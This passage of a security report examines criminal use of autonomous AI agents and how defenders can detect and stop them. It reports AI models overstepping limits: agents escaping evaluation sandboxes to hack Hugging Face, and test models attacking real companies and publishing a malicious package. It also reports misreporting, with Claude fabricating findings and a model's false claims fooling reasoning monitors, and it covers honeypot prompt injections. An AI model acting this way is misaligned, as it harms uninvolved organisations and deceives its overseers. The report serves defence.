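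It is also uncertain how closely the operator watched the agent. *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), by UT Austin RSOC, a security centre that serves Texas universities and state agencies, reports that the operator "had sent one instruction over Telegram and walked away". Unit 42 says only that it could not recover any further input. The operator may have been reading along and seen no reason to step in.

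### The operator did better by hand

Alongside the agent's work, the operator ran conventional attacks with search results and their own scanning scripts. All the confirmed successes came from these.

| Software attacked | Who ran the attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Langflow | Agent | Failed |
| n8n | Agent | Failed |
| Citrix NetScaler, which manages remote access to company networks | Operator | Data stolen from three organisations |
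| Marimo notebooks | Operator | Commands run on 11 systems |
| Apache Tomcat, a web server | Operator | Attempts against nine servers, no confirmed success |
| A Windows component for private network connections | Operator | Attempts against three systems, no confirmed success |

Unit 42 counts more than 460 targets across both kinds of attack but gives no separate total for the agent. The real number may be higher, because the operator had deleted a list of targets for one batch of attacks. Headlines about an autonomous campaign against hundreds of organisations therefore wrongly attribute a person's work to the agent.

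The three confirmed thefts were also modest. The NetScaler flaw let the operator read fragments of a device's memory, and they searched these for cookies that would let them take over a logged-in user's session. In IT Brew's *Unit 42 uncovers AI-enabled autonomous hacking campaign*, Andy Piazza, who directs threat research at Unit 42, said that "Overall, they weren't very successful" and that the same was true of most AI attacks the company was seeing.

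### How the operator's files became public

At some point the operator sent a command through Telegram, and the agent responded by starting a simple file server in the operator's home directory. An isolated folder would have been safer. Anyone who found the server's address could read the operator's access keys for AI services, attack scripts, target lists and command history, as well as the agent's session logs.

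Unit 42 attributes the exposure directly to autonomous execution. That is plausible, since the operator was careful elsewhere and routinely deleted attack files after using them. But Unit 42's account does not include the wording of the Telegram command, so the mistake could be the operator's, for naming the home directory, or the agent's, for choosing it when the command named no folder. Either way, the operator was present, but nobody reviewed the action before it took effect. A confirmation prompt that showed the folder might have prevented the exposure.

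Unit 42 adds that the agent left evidence "that would not have existed under manual execution". That is true of the session log, which records the agent's reasons as well as its commands. The scripts, keys and target lists would have been on the machine anyway, and human attackers also leave servers open.

Another Hermes operation was discovered in a similar way in July. Hunt.io's *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) describes three open directories that the security company found on a server in Hong Kong between 9 and 13 July. An agent running in "YOLO" mode, without approval prompts, had been exploring the Thai finance ministry's network. According to the news site The Record, hundreds of files were open to the public while the intrusion was in progress. They included stolen credentials, the agent's logs and evidence that the attackers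 had reached several of the ministry's systems.

The two cases show that attackers who use agents can expose themselves badly, but they are not evidence that this happens to them more often than to other attackers. Researchers learn most about the operators who make this mistake, and an attacker who ran Hermes but kept the server closed would be missing from the sample.

### What "loss of control" could mean

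MITRE says in its entry that an agent's autonomy means a loss of control for the attacker, but it doesn't explain the remark or give an example. Several distinct problems could fit it, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The agent in the Hermes log had a vague goal and filled in the details itself. Within one session, it changed the product it was attacking, the flaw it was targeting and the set of possible victims. Whether this counts as a loss depends on what the operator wanted. An operator looking for any vulnerable server would have been content.

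The agent searched for n8n servers in China, where its operator lives and where the police are most able to arrest them. The operator may have chosen this risk by asking for Chinese targets, but if they did not name a country, the agent chose it for them. An experienced criminal may avoid victims in their own country without thinking to include that in the agent's instructions, and an agent cannot be relied on to guess it.

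Wrong reports of success by agents are well documented, though the agent in the Hermes session recorded its failures plainly. The best evidence comes from the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers used Claude to break into companies and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers had to check its results, so the agent saved them less work than intended.

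An operator who doesn't check the agent's work may pass its errors on to the victim. According to JADEPUFFER's ransom note, customer data had been encrypted along with the configuration settings. But the code that Clark published encrypted only the settings, and the agent deleted customer databases. The encryption named in the note was also stronger than the database's default. With the key lost and the claim of a backup unsupported, the demand was wrong on most of the points that matter to a victim deciding whether to pay.

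A lack of skill could explain much of this. Scholes (2026), in *The "first" fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren't panicking (yet)*, reports that Aaron Walton, of the security company Expel, thought a person was still directing the model and looked distinctly unskilled. (Scholes lists the lack of a Bitcoin address among the signs, but the note did contain one, though it may not have been the operator's.) An unskilled person could have written an equally bad script by hand. They would also have gained little from watching the agent, since they might not have recognised a missing key as a problem. Supervision helps most when the supervisor knows more than the agent, but agents attract criminals partly because they appear to make that knowledge unnecessary.

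**Refusals** are documented in both the Nx attack and this campaign. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that, before Unit 42 contacted it, it had disabled an account it linked to the operator. Unit 42 infers that such obstacles "likely" pushed the operator towards DeepSeek. But the operator had used Claude Code for little more than testing a connection, so price or easier access from China could also explain the choice. A refusal can stop an unattended agent, because nobody is there to rewrite the request or switch models.

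Nothing suggests that the Hermes operator was unable to stop the agent. The program was on their side and took orders through Telegram. The danger of losing control of an agent is inferred mainly from attacks with no return channel, such as the one on Amazon Q, and from laboratory work on worms that their makers could not reliably recall. No published case describes a criminal who tried to stop an agent and failed.

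### Agents that went too far without a hostile operator

The remaining risk is damage beyond the intended target. Unit 42 found no such damage from the Hermes agent, since it never broke in. The clearest examples come from companies that were testing their own models and had strong reasons to keep them within bounds.

OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 incident describes agents that were trying to solve a cybersecurity evaluation inside a sandbox. The models ran without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its products. From 8 July, agents exploited an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a service that supplied them with software packages, and reached the internet. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, but they guessed that it might hold material relevant to their tasks. They used login tokens that people had left exposed online, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run code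 on 41 of its production servers and download four private code repositories.

Anthropic, in an assessment published in September 2026, examined four incidents in its own tests. Each model had to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, which a configuration error had made untrue, and did not state which systems were in scope. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours of active work. They went wrong in different ways:

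- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional one. It recognised that the company was real, assumed it was part of the exercise, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package in PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
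- **An internal research model** broke into outside accounts but stopped once it realised they were real. When researchers reran it from points in the same transcript, it usually continued.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task.

Opus 4.7's mistake is the easiest one for an attacker to repeat. A criminal who names a company in a system prompt probably won't list its addresses or say which similarly named businesses to leave alone. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7 was much less likely to go ahead when given added clues that the attack was unauthorized. A criminal's agent has no authorized scope to return to, so only a precise description of the target would help.

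In the Mythos 5 incident, the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it was not. Anthropic later tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed this incident because they also accepted the model's reasoning. An attacker who relies on an agent's summaries, or on a second model's reading of them, could be misled in the same way.

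Having the logs also doesn't guarantee that anyone notices. In August, Anthropic found its fourth incident, a January run that an earlier scan of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Anthropic and OpenAI owned the machines and employed people to watch them, so a lone criminal running several agents would probably notice less.

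The comparison has limits. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were stronger than most attackers' agents, and the tasks rewarded persistence at hacking. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* stresses that OpenAI had deliberately reduced the model's refusals, and warns that such disclosures can also serve as marketing for a model's abilities. That caution was reasonable in July, but OpenAI's later report is harder to read as an advertisement because it describes warnings that staff received and did not fully act on, and the security company CrowdStrike validated its key findings.

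### How the chance of an alarm grows

An unattended agent can take a great many actions, and each is an opportunity for a defender to notice. Suppose each action independently has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm. The chance that one action passes quietly is 0.999, and the chance that 1,000 in a row do so is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The chance of at least one alarm is therefore

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63, or about 63%.

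If each action has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm, 100 actions have about a 10% chance of raising at least one, and 10,000 almost certainly will. The 0.1% is an invented figure, but the risk grows with the number of actions for any small, constant chance. An agent that needs 1,000 steps for a job an expert could do in 100 is therefore much more likely to be detected, even if each step is as discreet as the expert's.

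The same calculation applies to the attacker's own mistakes. If one action in a thousand could expose the attacker as badly as the Hermes file server did, a long enough run would probably include such an action.

Real actions are not independent, though, and this can greatly change the answer. If a company's security software doesn't flag the first scan of a particular kind, it probably won't flag the next hundred like it. In an extreme case, the 1,000 actions consist of ten kinds, each repeated 100 times, and every kind either always raises an alarm or never does. If each kind has a 0.1% chance of being one that raises an alarm, the chance of at least one alarm is 1 − 0.999^10, or about 1%.

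Repetition can also make an attacker easier to detect. One failed login attracts little attention, but fifty in a minute may trigger a rule that counts them, so each attempt adds to the risk. The risk also depends on the action, since deleting a database is more conspicuous than listing a folder.

The calculation also assumes that one defender could see all the actions. The Hermes agent contacted about 40 n8n servers to check their versions, so the owner of any one server may have seen only a few requests. The assumption fits much better when an agent spends a week inside one company's network.

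On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to agents scanning its research network, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. After a second alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised Artifactory service offline and blocked the route the agents had used. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within days agents had found another way out. An unattended agent may carry on where a human intruder who suspected detection might go quiet or leave, which gives slow defenders more than one chance to stop it.

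### Why a criminal might accept the risks

An attacker who does not care whom they hurt can ignore much of this. Damage to the wrong company was a serious failure for Anthropic, but a criminal may lose nothing from it or from a wasted session. UT Austin RSOC argues that an agent makes no judgement about whether a small college is worth an attacker's afternoon, "because the afternoon costs nothing". The Hermes agent failed twice, and its operator could have run it again the next day.

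This argument is strong for attacks that need to succeed only occasionally, such as searching the internet for any server with a particular flaw, and for attacks meant only to destroy, such as the Amazon Q attack.

It is weaker for extortion, where losing one victim's key gives later victims a reason not to pay. Computing isn't quite free either, and Unit 42 thinks the Hermes agent probably checked only a sample of the n8n servers to save on it.

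Exposure is the hardest drawback to dismiss because it affects the operator. The Hermes operator's tools, access keys and targets are no longer secret. Unit 42 also published the operator's aliases and the city where they are based, but reported no arrest. A criminal who considers prosecution unlikely could replace the keys, change names and continue.

The Hermes operator seems to have weighed these risks differently for different victims. They let the agent search Chinese servers indiscriminately, but worked by hand against a Malaysian government body, returning over several days and taking more care to hide where the traffic came from. That fits an attacker who delegates only where mistakes have minor consequences, although they may have trusted their own NetScaler exploit more than the agent. The attackers in Thailand were less cautious and ran an agent without approval prompts inside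 a finance ministry, where discovery could end the whole operation.

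## How defenders can prevent, detect and stop such agents

No standard list of countermeasures exists for agents that attackers deploy. In late August 2026, MITRE's D3FEND page for the technique still linked it to no digital artifacts. The countermeasures MITRE listed for the OpenClaw cases help an agent's owner, but an attacker who deploys an agent can leave them all out. Prompt injection filters don't help either, because the attacker writes the agent's instructions.

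Defenders depend mostly on ordinary controls over code, accounts and networks. Controls that act before an agent starts matter most, because an agent can complete much of an attack before anyone reads an alert. Eric Loui, an analyst at the security company CrowdStrike, described an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina in which the attacker named the target and asked the model for a way in. The agent found and exploited a database flaw within about 90 minutes, according to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026).

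### Controlling what runs on a developer's machine

The Amazon Q, Nx and Cline attacks all reached developers through software they trusted. Turning on npm's `ignore-scripts` setting stops packages from running their own scripts during installation. It would have stopped the Nx malware and kept the Cline release from fetching OpenClaw. Some packages need such scripts to finish installing, so somebody has to make exceptions. The setting would not have stopped the code added to the Amazon Q extension, which ran when the user opened the editor.

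A company can also wait before it accepts new releases. The last malicious Nx packages were gone within twelve hours, so a two-day wait would have avoided them. But waiting only works if someone finds the problem in that time and the publisher withdraws the bad version. Amazon replaced its compromised release after about 31 hours. A tool that picks the newest version at least two days old could still have chosen the compromised release once it reached that age, unless Amazon had also withdrawn it. Cline marked its bad version as deprecated, so an updating tool would have to skip deprecated versions to avoid it.

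Delaying every update also makes a company an easier target, because attackers' tools such as exploit_agent look for systems whose owners haven't yet installed a published fix. Delays make most sense for routine updates to developers' tools, with a faster route for security fixes. But fast patching is also risky. Johnson mentions recent outages in the United States that seem to come partly from widespread patching of flaws that AI had found.

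An approved list of agent software would keep an unapproved agent such as OpenClaw from running. It would not have stopped the Nx malware from launching Claude Code on a machine where the company allowed it, nor would it have blocked Amazon's official extension at most companies, because they would have approved it. Approved lists are more useful on machines where nobody needs an agent, such as a database server or an accountant's laptop, because the company can block every known agent program there without disrupting anyone's work.

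Administrators can also turn off the permission-bypass modes, using `disableBypassPermissionsMode` in Anthropic's Claude Code and `disableYoloMode` in Google's Gemini CLI. The setting has to be in a file that only an administrator can change, because malware running under a developer's account can edit that developer's configuration.

Turning off bypass mode would have hindered the Nx agents but not fully stopped them. In Manual mode, Claude Code could still have searched the disk, but it could not have written the list that the malware was waiting for. The malware's fixed code would have taken the tokens anyway. The setting also has no effect on a harness that the attacker brings.

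### Limiting what the account can reach

Restricting an account's permissions limits any agent that runs under it, whatever its model or harness. If a developer's everyday login to the company's cloud is read-only, an agent using that login can't alter or delete the company's servers. The UNC6426 intruders became cloud administrators because a role meant for deploying software could also create new roles. Removing that permission would have blocked the route they used.

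Short-lived credentials help most when an attacker steals them to use later. Most of the GitHub tokens stolen in the Nx attack still worked a day later, but nearly all would have been useless if they had expired after an hour. Short expiry times are less effective against an agent on the machine, which can use a credential as soon as it finds one and may be able to request a new one when the old one expires.

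In one intrusion from Unit 42's November 2026 report, an agent got onto a cloud server belonging to a US hospitality and gaming company and tried to obtain the temporary credentials that AWS gives to such servers. The company had blocked the older of two ways to request them, so the agent tried the newer one, which worked, according to Faisal (2026) in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed*, a news summary of the report. The agent then listed the contents of 20 AWS services in eight regions and went straight for payment and financial data.

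Blocking the older method is standard advice and still good. It protects against outsiders who trick a web server into fetching its credentials for them, but much less against someone who can already run commands on the server. Against that attacker, defenders can still limit the permissions of the server's role. If the role can read only the one storage area the server needs, an agent has little to list.

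### Signs of an agent at work

A running agent leaves several kinds of trace, but nearly all have innocent explanations, because developers run the same programs with the same flags.

| Sign | Common innocent cause | Where it is most suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| An installer or background process starts an agent | Automated tests, scheduled jobs | A laptop, during installation of a package |
| Permission-bypass flag | Developers who dislike prompts | A machine or account that has never used it |
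| Traffic to a model service | Everyday use of AI tools | A server with no AI software |
| Unusual model bill | A large project, a badly configured agent | A key that nobody remembers using |
| Rapid, varied commands | A developer's own agent | A web server's account |

Alerting on the bypass-mode flag alone would overwhelm a security team. Suppose a company has 200 developers who each start five agent sessions a day. If a quarter of those sessions use bypass mode, the share Anthropic reported for interactive sessions in August, the team gets 250 alerts a day, or 5,000 in a month of 20 working days. If one real attack occurred that month, it would account for only one of about 5,000 alerts.

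Now suppose the rule also requires that a package installer started the agent, and suppose this is true of one in a thousand legitimate bypass sessions. The team would then get about five false alarms a month, and one alert in six would be the real attack. These numbers are invented, apart from the 25%, but they show why defenders should combine signs. Operating systems can record which program started which, so this information is usually available if someone has chosen to collect it.

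This combination would have caught the Nx agents but probably not the one in the Amazon Q attack, because the editor's extension tried to start that agent, and developers routinely start agents from their editors. The better clue was the same first request appearing on many machines within hours, which Amazon could see but its customers could not.

Traffic to an outside language model service is a good sign of an agent on servers but a poor one on developers' laptops. It would have exposed the NYU prototype on a company server that had no reason to contact a language model. An agent that uses a model on a compromised machine inside the network would not need to send requests to an outside service, so defenders also need to watch for internal machines that suddenly start sending requests to a server with graphics processors.

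Organisations can detect long-running abuse from their bills for AI model use. Most of these charges come from use of an API, the interface through which one program uses another. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, includes abnormal API usage among the signs of an attack that organisations should monitor, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). But bills arrive late, and a short attack adds too little to them to be noticed. The NYU team put the cost of a complete ransomware run at about $0.70. Spending limits on each API key are more useful than a monthly review because they also cap the loss.

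### How fast and how talkative

Unit 42's November report gives the best published measurements of how agents behave on victims' systems. Dekel and Fakterman tracked more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026. In each, the attacker planted a webshell through a vulnerable web application, then handed over to an agent. A person still chose the goals and made the strategic decisions. The agents may have run elsewhere, but their commands still left traces on the victims' machines.

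Speed was the clearest trace. According to Faisal, the median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was typing and 1.4 seconds after the agent took over. In one attack, the agent was active for 140 minutes over two days and ran about 800 different commands, an average of one every 10.5 seconds. That average is much longer than the median gap, so the commands probably came in quick bursts with long pauses between them. A detection rule that averages over an hour could miss these bursts, so counting commands over a minute or two should work better.

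Commands that arrive quickly and also change in response to errors are a much better sign of an agent than either feature alone. Ordinary scripts are even faster, but they run the commands their authors wrote. In one of the campaigns, an agent tried five different ways of gaining higher privileges after earlier attempts failed, and compiled its own attack code on the target when ready-made programs did not work. In another, an agent used stolen credentials to move from a Linux server to a Windows one, and within half an hour had placed webshells in more than 40 locations.

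In every campaign, the agents also printed section headings to organise the output of their commands. In more than half of the campaigns, their scripts contained notes on what they were doing and why, and JADEPUFFER's code was full of such commentary. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) recommends searching for it in scripts, command lines and logs, because human attackers rarely document their intentions.

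Commentary in a script shows that a model wrote it, but models now write much legitimate code too. The commentary is useful evidence when it appears where no developer should be working, such as a web server's upload folder, or when it describes something hostile, such as which database to steal first.

This fits Google's finding that such tools trade stealth for speed and leave noisy traces, as Otto reported on 16 November. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees that the current tools are easy to detect, but warns that this may change "if future frameworks prioritise stealth" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The noise comes partly from the attackers' choices. Headings and comments are typical of current models, so defenders should not rely on them alone for detection. An agent in an unfamiliar system has to explore it, which is a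 more durable source of noise.

The noise an agent makes also helps defenders only if it reaches someone who acts on it. OpenAI's staff saw an alert about their own agents and let the evaluation continue. With a median of 1.4 seconds between commands, an agent can run hundreds of them while an analyst is still opening the first alert, so some of the response has to be automatic. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, recently warned that autonomous defensive systems are not yet mature enough to rely on, according to Martin. Limited automation still seems reasonable. For example, if an agent program starts on a database server that has never run one, the company can automatically cut the server's outside connections and investigate afterwards. But cutting off every developer who uses a bypass flag would halt work.

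### Decoys, and tests for a language model

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that a defender leaves where an intruder might look. No legitimate program needs it, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. Agents seem particularly likely to fall for decoys. The NCSC says the new attack tools search exhaustively, and an agent that collects every key it can find will also collect the fake ones.

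Decoys could also have helped after the Nx attack, when most of the organisations that Wiz contacted had noticed nothing. A decoy key in a developer's configuration files would have been stolen with the real ones, and the first attempt to use it would have alerted the owner. False alarms are rare, but a developer's own agent or a tool that tests leaked keys might cause one by trying the decoy.

A honeypot can test whether its visitor is a language model. Palisade Research built an early one in 2024, which Reworr and Volkov describe in *LLM Agent Honeypot*. It imitated a vulnerable server and included hidden instructions that a model might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. It also measured how quickly each visitor replied, since a person who noticed the trick would take longer to answer. In about three months it recorded over eight million break-in attempts, eight of which appeared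 to come from AI agents.

That share was roughly one in a million, which is useful evidence about 2024 but very weak evidence about now. By the summer of 2026, JADEPUFFER's agent had acted on text planted on a target, and another attacker's agent had sent its complete instructions to Symantec's honeypot. These individual cases can't show how far the share has risen, but defenders learned from them what the agents were after and how their operators had set them up.

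This test can miss models that ignore the planted instructions, and it is likely to miss more of them over time. The instructions are a form of prompt injection, used here by the defender, and AI companies train their models to resist prompt injection. In the Trajectory Labs tests, injections almost never worked against Anthropic's latest models. Those tests used different text for a different purpose, but models would presumably resist a honeypot's instructions to some degree too. A visitor that follows the planted text is very probably a model, but ignoring it doesn't show that a visitor is a human or a script.

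Defenders should also keep the planted text harmless. A shopping assistant or a search company's agent may enter a honeypot by mistake, and if it followed a planted instruction to delete its files, the defender would have attacked an innocent party. The text only needs to get the visitor to reveal what it is.

### What the model's provider can do

A company that provides a model sees the requests an agent sends, often including the attacker's goal. It can train the model to refuse such requests, and it can close the account and tell others what it saw. OpenAI, for example, refused some of the Hermes operator's requests and disabled an account. Anthropic banned the accounts involved in the espionage campaign it disclosed in November 2025, and it notified affected organisations.

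Closing an account is awkward when it belongs to the victim. In the Nx attack, the malware used developers' own subscriptions, so a ban would have stopped the agents but also locked out the developers. A warning to the account's owner would be better. The owners never saw the models' refusals in that attack. If a provider notified the owner when a model refused a request that looked like credential theft, even a failed attack would give the owner an early warning. Some warnings would be false alarms, since security staff and curious developers make similar requests, but an email is easy to ignore.

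Provider controls only work on activity the provider can see. The NCSC says attackers combine their tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". If an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own hardware, no provider sees the requests. With a reseller, the provider sees an account that many people share, and banning it may delay the attacker only until they find another reseller. Loui said that in the older models many attackers use, "the safeguards are easy to overcome". Refusals and bans still make attacks harder and push some attackers towards weaker models, but that advantage is shrinking as open-weight models improve.

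Shared reports also help defenders against attackers who use no commercial model. Threat analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new malware for each target, which makes it harder to recognise a group by its tools. Faisal draws the same conclusion from Unit 42's findings. In shared reports, descriptions of behaviour, such as bursts of commands under printed headings, therefore stay useful for longer than lists of known bad files, which quickly go out of date.

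The programs that drive the attacks are more stable. The NCSC named Artex as the most prominent at present, and also listed Cairn, PentAGI, RedAmon, Xalgorix and Darkmoon. These began as red-teaming tools, but attackers have used them against real targets. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that Google saw Cairn in intrusions aimed at organisations in sectors including US aerospace, and a tool based on PentAGI scanning organisations across Asia. In *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), Google and Mandiant had already published guidance on repairing the damage from such intrusions. The NCSC cautions that "different tools come and go", so a company that blocks these six by name will need to keep updating the list.

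### After a defender finds one

The first step is usually to isolate the affected machine from the network. This stops an agent that relies on a hosted model, because it can no longer reach the model, and cuts off an agent that sends its commands from outside. It does not stop an agent whose model runs on the same machine. If files keep disappearing after isolation, defenders have to suspend or kill the agent's process, even if this loses some evidence in memory.

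Isolation also leaves any stolen credentials working elsewhere. The company should use a trusted machine to revoke every key and token the affected account could read, and then check that the old ones fail. Cline deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active for the attacker to use. Testing the exposed token would have revealed the mistake.

Defenders can easily overlook keys to AI services. Unit 42 found that the agents in the ten-hour intrusion had taken master keys to the victim's cloud AI systems. An attacker who still has such a key can keep running agents at the victim's expense, even after losing access to every machine in the network. Revoking a model key can also stop an agent that nobody has located, if the agent depends on that key. This may stop the victim's own AI tools too, so it helps to give each tool its own key beforehand.

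Before anyone wipes and rebuilds the machine, investigators should copy what the agent left behind: its system prompt, its configuration, the record of its tool calls and any notes or lists it wrote. The attacker's purpose may be written there in plain language, whereas with ordinary malware investigators often have to work it out from the code. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew that in the Hermes case the researchers could read the instructions that the operator gave the models.

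This evidence can vanish quickly. The Nx malware's file list was in a temporary folder, and under the Amazon Q instructions, the agent would have kept its only record of deletions on the disk it was erasing. Claude Code saves session transcripts on the user's machine and by default deletes them after 30 days. A company that copies such logs to a separate system as they are written will still have them if the machine is lost. The model's provider may also have a copy of the requests, so it helps to ask the provider early to preserve them.

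Investigators should not treat an agent's log as a reliable account of what happened. It records commands and their results, but also the model's own statements about them, which may be wrong. Claude, for example, overstated its findings in the 2025 espionage campaign. If, according to the log, the agent copied a customer database, the company should look for the transfer in its network records before deciding whether to tell customers. An AI assistant asked to summarize the log may follow the instructions that the attacker wrote in it for the agent, so the assistant should work on a copy and have no tools that can change anything.

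Lewis Silkin relays advice to test the response plan regularly and to keep an offline copy of it with important contact details, because a plan stored only on the compromised system is useless.

### Would good practice have been enough?

The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with effects ranging from outages to compromised systems. It said that none of the weaknesses were new and that "nearly everything" the agency had seen "can be prevented" by good security practice. In the fuller statement that Johnson quotes, the remedies also include diligent use of technical controls and modern approaches such as zero trust, in which a network checks every request instead of trusting whatever is already inside.

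John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google Threat Intelligence Group, told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only faster and at greater scale, Matthews reports. For example, JADEPUFFER relied on a known flaw and a default password, and the agents in the ten-hour intrusion relied on passwords left in source code. The agents found these weaknesses quickly, but the systems' owners could have removed all of them beforehand.

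The NCSC's "nearly everything" shouldn't be stretched to cover supply-chain attacks, in which the agent comes with a trusted update. The NCSC was describing attacks that search an organisation's internet-facing systems for weaknesses. In the Amazon case, the malicious code reached developers who followed good practice by installing the official extension and keeping it up to date. They could have limited the damage by using restricted cloud accounts, but only Amazon could have prevented the release.

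"Can be prevented" is also a weaker claim than it seems. If best practice means patching everything promptly, leaving no keys exposed and checking every request, almost any break-in will turn out to have involved a lapse. Few organisations manage all of that all of the time, and the work is growing. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand flaws in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Old lapses have also become more dangerous. The NCSC says that a forgotten key which might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes".

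The NCSC's view is compatible with Unit 42's gloomier warning in August that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). Even when the remedies are familiar, defenders can lose ground if attackers find gaps faster than owners close them. Unit 42, unlike the NCSC, belongs to a company that sells defences, but Chismon also expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

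The assessment is most useful for setting priorities. An organisation that still has default passwords and unpatched servers will gain more from fixing those than from buying a tool that detects AI agents. However, the assessment covers only what the agency had seen by late November, which involved tools it called noisy and models it called cheap. About a week later, NCSC warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".
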